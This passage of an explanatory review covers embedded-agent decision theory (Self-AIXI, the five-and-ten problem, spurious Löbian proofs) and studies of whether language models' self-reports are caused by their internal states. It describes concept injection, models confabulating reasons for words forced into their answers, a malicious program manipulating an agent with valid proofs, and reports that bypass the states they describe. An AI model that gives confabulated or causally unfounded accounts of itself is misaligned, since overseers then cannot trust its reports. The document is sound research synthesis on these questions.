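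Adding the policy to the list doesn't guarantee that the first requirement is met. The addition changes Self-AIXI's predictions, which may change the actions it prefers, so that it no longer follows the policy we added. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the original paper left this problem open, and solves it with reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues use them similarly to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

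Self-AIXI retains some of AIXI's separation from the world. It updates its two sets of hypotheses separately, so seeing an exact copy of itself turn left doesn't change the weight it gives to any of its own policies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a different limitation in the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. That version still has unlimited computing power, so it can already complete any calculation and would gain nothing from a faster processor. This makes it unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

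### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof may learn exactly what it is going to do, and this can lead it to choose badly even in a very easy case. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent, A, and its universe, U, are both programs:

- U returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10.
- A spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

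By the recursion theorem, each program can refer to the text of the other. It seems that A should never find a proof in favour of the $5. But if it searches for long enough, it always does. Let S be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

1. Suppose S has a proof that A can find in time.
2. Then A finds it and returns 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
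4. The second half is also true, because A does not return 10, and in standard logic a conditional with a false first part is true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so A's proof system can carry it out and prove □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Since A's search is finite, a rigorous version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

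Everything the system has proved is true. A takes the $5, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true. "A = 10 → U = 10" is also true, and follows directly from the text of U. The two sentences would conflict only if A took the $10.

Although A's proofs are valid and it has an accurate copy of its own text, it uses the sentence in a way that doesn't suit what the symbols stand for. In Smith's terms, the arrow designates a relation that holds whenever the first part is false, but A's program treats the conditional as a forecast of what A would gain.

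Probabilities run into a related problem. The usual way to evaluate the $10 is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that A takes it:

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

If A is certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0, which has no value.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the problem to a hidden rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Löb's theorem turns any rule of this form into a proof that the agent will take the action in the rule. *pitfalls with proofs* likewise says that an agent is vulnerable if it is generally willing to obey proofs about what it will do.

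### Repairs and the actions an agent doesn't take

A could search for short proofs first and act on the first full comparison it finds. Demski and Garrabrant agree that it would then take the $10, because the correct comparison has a very short proof. But this depends on the universe being easy to calculate. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what would have seemed wisest in advance) describes a universe that runs a long computation before paying out the $10. The misleading proof can be shorter than the correct one because it doesn't have to cover that computation. Searching in order of length therefore relies on the best action also being the easiest to reason about.

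The same post shows that an agent can be manipulated even if it acts only on valid proofs, because a malicious program can give it a valid proof that makes it take the $5. If the warehouse robot checked each proof from its new controller, that would guard against invalid reasoning, but a valid proof could still lead the robot to a bad choice.

#### Defying the proof

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a repair in which the agent is willing to defy a proof that it will take a particular action. For example, A could first look for a proof that it won't return 5 or that it won't return 10. If it finds one, it immediately returns the number the proof ruled out.

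Suppose the system proves A = 10 → U = 0. It can also prove A = 10 → U = 10 from the text of U, and together these imply that A will not return 10. If the opening search is long enough to find that proof, A returns 10, and the system can verify this by calculation, so it has proved a contradiction. Therefore, if the system is consistent, A never finds the misleading proof, and it takes the $10. The argument from Löb's theorem fails at line 2, because a proof of S no longer makes A return 5.

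This repair assumes that the agent can rely on a conditional about an action it doesn't take, as long as it can't prove that it won't take that action. That condition is enough here because the text of U determines both payoffs. But the repair also makes it unsafe for the agent to learn certain true facts about itself. For example, if an engineer proved from outside that a robot with this rule would never drive off the loading dock, and then added the result to the robot's axioms, the robot would drive off.

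#### Collecting every proof

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* suggests that the agent find all the provable maps from actions to payoffs, instead of stopping at the first. One map may give a payoff of 0 for taking the $10, but another gives the correct payoff of 10. If the agent chooses the action with the highest payoff in any map, the 0 doesn't affect its choice. A map could mislead the agent only by giving too high a payoff for the $5, and taking the $5 would show that map to be wrong.

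This works only if the true payoff of every action can be proved, including the actions the agent won't take. It is also hard to know when to stop searching for maps. According to a reply to the proposal, stopping after one map brings the problem back, and nobody knows whether stopping at some fixed length also does. Finding all the maps would require something like a halting oracle.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* instead has the agent reason about a similar agent, its double, using a counter that increases at each decision. The agent must assume that its double has the same payoffs. But if the agent can prove that the double takes the $5, then "if my double takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, as before, only because its condition is false.

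#### Uncertainty and experiment

A real robot can't be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty avoids dividing by zero, but it may give the agent a very odd picture of its alternatives. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that going right would mean it had gone insane, with many other bad consequences, so it keeps going left.

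The agent could instead try each action now and then, at moments it can't predict. If it faces many similar choices, it will learn from experience that taking the $10 gets it $10.

Without such experiments, even a good learner may never correct its mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version of the five-and-ten problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, whose probabilities normally improve as it computes. The paper concludes that untaken actions are a major obstacle because the agent can't observe their results. If the agent's probability of taking the $10 falls towards zero, so does its probability of taking the $10 and getting nothing. Both probabilities are then accurate, but their ratio can stay wrong.

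Random experiments show what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might excuse it, so the experiment would make stealing look profitable. But the interviewer would never hire an applicant whose policy was to steal.

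#### Cutting the agent out of the world

*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent shouldn't infer the value of an imagined choice from the fact that it made the choice. One way to follow this advice is to replace A's output in the universe program with an input, a:

U(a) = 5 if a = 5, and 10 if a = 10

The agent calculates U(5) and U(10), compares them and takes the $10. The comparison doesn't depend on what A returns, so a proof that A returns 5 doesn't affect it. The reflective-oracle agents of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano evaluate their actions this way. People seem to do something similar when they imagine taking the $5 and think only about ending up with $5.

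This gives the right answer, but someone first has to decide which part of the universe is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that separating the agent from everything else is most of the difficulty, and that an agent inside the universe can't observe where the division lies. A body model avoids this problem because an engineer has already connected the commands to the motors.

When an agent compares actions by replacing outputs in its model of the world, the choice of which outputs to replace matters most if the world contains a second copy of the agent. Suppose two robots with identical deterministic programs and the same information play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If each replaces only its own output, it concludes that defecting is better whatever the other does, and both defect. If each replaces the output of both copies, it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection,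 and both cooperate. The program's text is the same in both cases, and decision theorists disagree about whether one robot should treat the other's choice as its own.

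## Whether language models' reports about their internal states are caused by those states

Smith designed 3-Lisp so that a program's description of its state always came from that state. Nobody builds such a connection into a language model, which learns to talk about itself as it learns to talk about anything else, by predicting text. A model that writes "I am a transformer-based language model" may be right only because its training text describes such systems. That text also contains many descriptions by people of their own thoughts. When a model describes its thoughts, it may be imitating those descriptions, or the state it describes may have caused its description.

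A language model passes each token of text through a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's *activations*, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can test whether the model's internal states cause its reports about them because they can record the activations and change them while the model runs.

### Causal links and privileged access

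In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the account most probably imitated human writers.

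Their positive example is *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The user chooses it for each conversation, so a model can't have learned its value in training. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The causal chain is clear:

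temperature → style of the sentence → reasoning about the style → report

Gemini was not always right, and Comșa and Shanahan offered the example to clarify a concept, without measuring how often it works.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone who read the sentence could make the same inference. A woman whose temperature was taken while she slept can read the thermometer when she wakes and correctly report a fever. The fever caused her report, but she hasn't introspected. They therefore require introspection to involve *privileged access*, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

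They repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a "factual" one, they nearly always reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Models judged the temperature of their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither did better than chance. The wording of the prompt explains these reports better than the temperature does.

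Which criterion is better depends partly on what the reports are for. If engineers want a model to tell them things that an outside evaluator could not find out as easily, the model needs privileged access. Both criteria require less than Smith's causal connection, which runs in two directions. Gemini, for example, can't change its temperature by changing its report.

### Predicting one's own answers

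In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They asked questions such as whether the model's answer to a certain prompt would be an even or odd number. The model had to reply without writing out the answer or any reasoning, and the researchers checked its prediction by running the prompt separately. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

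They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. Since both had seen the same kind of evidence, the examples alone don't explain Llama's advantage. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, so the model wasn't just repeating old facts about itself.

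The model could do all this without inspecting a current state. Binder and his co-authors suggest that it may work out its answer without writing it down and then report a property of that answer, much as a program with access to its own source code can run that code to find out what it would do. The models had trouble with longer outputs, such as stories.

There is also a simpler explanation of the advantage. Similar models predict each other well, and no model is more similar to another than it is to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence, S₁, and an ungrammatical one, S₂, in two ways:

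direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)
stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct preference compares how likely the model is to produce each sentence. The stated preference compares its possible answers when asked which sentence is better English. The researchers averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-identical model.

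After allowing for similarity between models, the researchers found that a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. They tested 294 sentence pairs, excluding those on which the models were nearly unanimous. Even within one model, the correlation between stated preferences and those measured directly from its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when models chose between two continuations of a text, including random strings of words with no right answer. The models judged grammar well above chance, so they were answering the question asked. A correct judgement about grammar is therefore poor evidence that a model's answer is based on the probabilities it uses to generate text.

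This doesn't refute Binder's result, because these models weren't trained in self-prediction. But it means a model's advantage over a very different model, such as Llama's over GPT-4o, is weak evidence of privileged access.

### Injecting a concept

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models from Anthropic, using four criteria for introspective awareness:

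- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** if the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
- **Internality:** the state's influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. This excludes the temperature example.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents a fact about its state, such as that it is having a thought about love, before or while it reports it. An impulse to say "love" that happens to complete the sentence "I am thinking about" isn't enough.

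To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a *vector*, a list of numbers that can be added to the model's activations. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector on some trials, and asked the model whether it detected anything.

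With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey tested several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Test | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The vector makes any answer more likely to be "yes" | Inject it during unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | No increase in "yes" answers |
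| The model notices the word in its own output | Count only detections that come before the word | About 20 per cent success |
| The model claims a detection so that it can mention the word | Invite it to name a concept even if it detects nothing | Detection on 18 per cent of 50 trials |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random vectors | 9 detections in 100 trials, at a much higher strength |

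In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected state had affected what the model wrote without causing the model to report it.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. An unrelated vector had a weaker effect, and injecting "bread" after the forced word had no similar effect. The text of the conversation was the same each time, so the model's answer must also have depended on activations from before the word appeared.

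### Replications and further controls

The first explanation in the table applies to some smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a vector into Llama-3.1-8B made "yes" more likely whatever the question. The effect on questions about injected thoughts had a 0.999 correlation with the effect on factual questions whose answer was "no". Such a model may therefore say "yes" without having detected anything, so the researchers trained models on the harder task of identifying which sentence's activations had been disturbed.

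Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), replicated the detection result in an open model, Qwen-32B, with a stricter procedure. They injected the concept vector only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, and stopped before asking about it. The vector was no longer acting on the model as it answered, so any detection had to come from traces in the stored activations. They also checked the probabilities of the possible answers for faint signals that a sampled reply could hide.

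A low detection rate may partly reflect reluctance to report. Lindsey found that models without the later training that turns them into assistants had no net success at the task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also traces detection to this training, and reports that detecting an injection and identifying its content rely on largely distinct mechanisms. *Latent Introspection* reports that suppressing the activation patterns that make a model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

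Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argue that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. The models they tested tended to guess common words such as "apple". In a report like "I detect a thought about apples", the injection may therefore have caused "I detect a thought", while "about apples" is a guess. This explanation can't account for Lindsey's 20 per cent, which counts only trials where Opus 4.1 named the right concept.

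Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh et al. added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models' reports seem to track whether something is unusual, whatever caused it. Singh et al. couldn't run the test on Lindsey's models because researchers outside Anthropic don't have the access it requires.

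Singh and his co-authors also re-examined an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model or better. When the team replaced the groups with arbitrary ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group. The original result may therefore show only that the model can classify sentences by meaning, not that it can read its own activations.

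Other work finds that some states affect a model without appearing in its reports, so a model's failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares reports under real interventions with those under sham interventions, random vectors and the judgements of an outside observer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) uses similar controls and describes an injected "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and was still detectable in its activations where the answer formed. Researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. Yet no way of asking about the state produced more reports of it than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

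### The part of a state that reaches a report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated why some internal states are easier to report than others. For each word, they found a direction in the activations that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They define a state's *J-space* component as the part that a few of these directions can describe.

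Researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model output "Rugby".

They then split the vectors for various concepts into two parts and repeated the experiment with each part, at equal strength:

| Part of the concept's vector | Share of the vector's variance | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five answers |
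|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% |

When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, the effect of the part outside it fell to zero. The method selects directions by their effect on words, so it guarantees some connection between the J-space and speech. The more important finding is that the much larger remainder has so little effect on reports, which the method doesn't guarantee.

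A model can also use information that isn't in this reportable form. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the next word of a passage that required an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the leading J-space words. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the J-space as the model processed the same passage. Its report about grammar therefore depends on a representation that it doesn't need for writing grammatically. This fits the weak correlations that Song, Mahowald and Hu found between models' answers about sentences and how likely the models are to write those sentences.

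### Training models to report

*Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training enables even models much smaller than Lindsey's to detect injections reliably. But accurate reports after training don't prove that the state caused them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct answers led to *causal bypass*, in which the model produces the right report through a process that doesn't depend on the state. Intervening on the state during training reduced this.

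*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines models that have learned new preferences and are asked to report them in a separate conversation. The models acquired the behaviour long before they could describe it faithfully. The researchers then looked for the immediate causes of the behaviour and the reports, and found evidence that faithful reports share a localised cause with the knowledge they describe. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the reports are caused by the states they describe, because a model could also report accurately if it had learned the behaviour and the description separately, without a shared cause.

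### Covarying with a state and standing for it

A report caused by an internal state may not be about that state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' overall size passes a threshold. The output depends on the internal state by a private route and may be very reliable, but this shows only that the output changes with the state. Similarly, a language model relies on its activations when it classifies a film review as hostile, but its answer is about the review rather than the activations.

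A language model always uses its activations, but that doesn't show that it also has descriptions of them, as a reflective program has of its own state. In Smith's terms, the model would need one structure that designates another. A rule of 2-Lisp makes '2 designate the numeral 2. Nobody has defined such a rule for a language model's activations, so evidence that one designates another has to come from how the model uses them.

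Suppose researchers think that an internal structure M stands for another state, S. They could look for several kinds of evidence:

- **M and S can come apart.** Changing M alone should change the report but not the other effects of S. Changing S while holding M fixed should leave the model with a false report.
- **M is specific.** It should distinguish an injected thought from an unusual prompt, which the models in the gaslight test often failed to do.
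- **M concerns the model and not the text.** Lindsey injected a word while a model read an unrelated sentence. At above-chance rates, models could both name the word as their "thought" and copy the sentence exactly, so they did not simply mistake the injected word for input.
- **M has uses besides the report.** For example, a model that knew someone had injected a thought might give less weight to conclusions based on it.

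Singh and his co-authors treat the first kind of evidence as a practical sign of such a representation, not as part of its definition. Gurnee's experiments come close to providing this evidence, because they change reports by altering a small part of the state. But that part represents rugby, and a report about the model's own state needs something that represents the model as thinking of rugby. One of the experiments may include a representation of this kind. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the J-space contained "orange" and also "thinking" and "imagine". They take the last two words to represent the act of imagining, but the words could instead represent the instruction, since the prompt had asked the model to concentrate. Inducing the same state without mentioning thought in the prompt would help decide between these interpretations.

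How much of this a model needs also depends on the theory of introspection. Singh and his co-authors criticise the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states. Some philosophers think that people know their own minds largely by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, and a language model could meet that standard more easily. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, claims that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own policies and acquire it without explicit training. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Lindsey claims only a limited, unreliable and functional kind of awareness, and advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from it. Gurnee and co-authors take no position on whether their findings bear on subjective experience.

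Lindsey's forced-word experiment shows that it can be hard to tell what a report is about even when its cause is known. After the injection, the model reports that it meant to say "bread". This may be true as a description of its activations before the word appeared, because they contained a representation of bread, but it is false as an account of how the word got into the answer, because Lindsey put it there.
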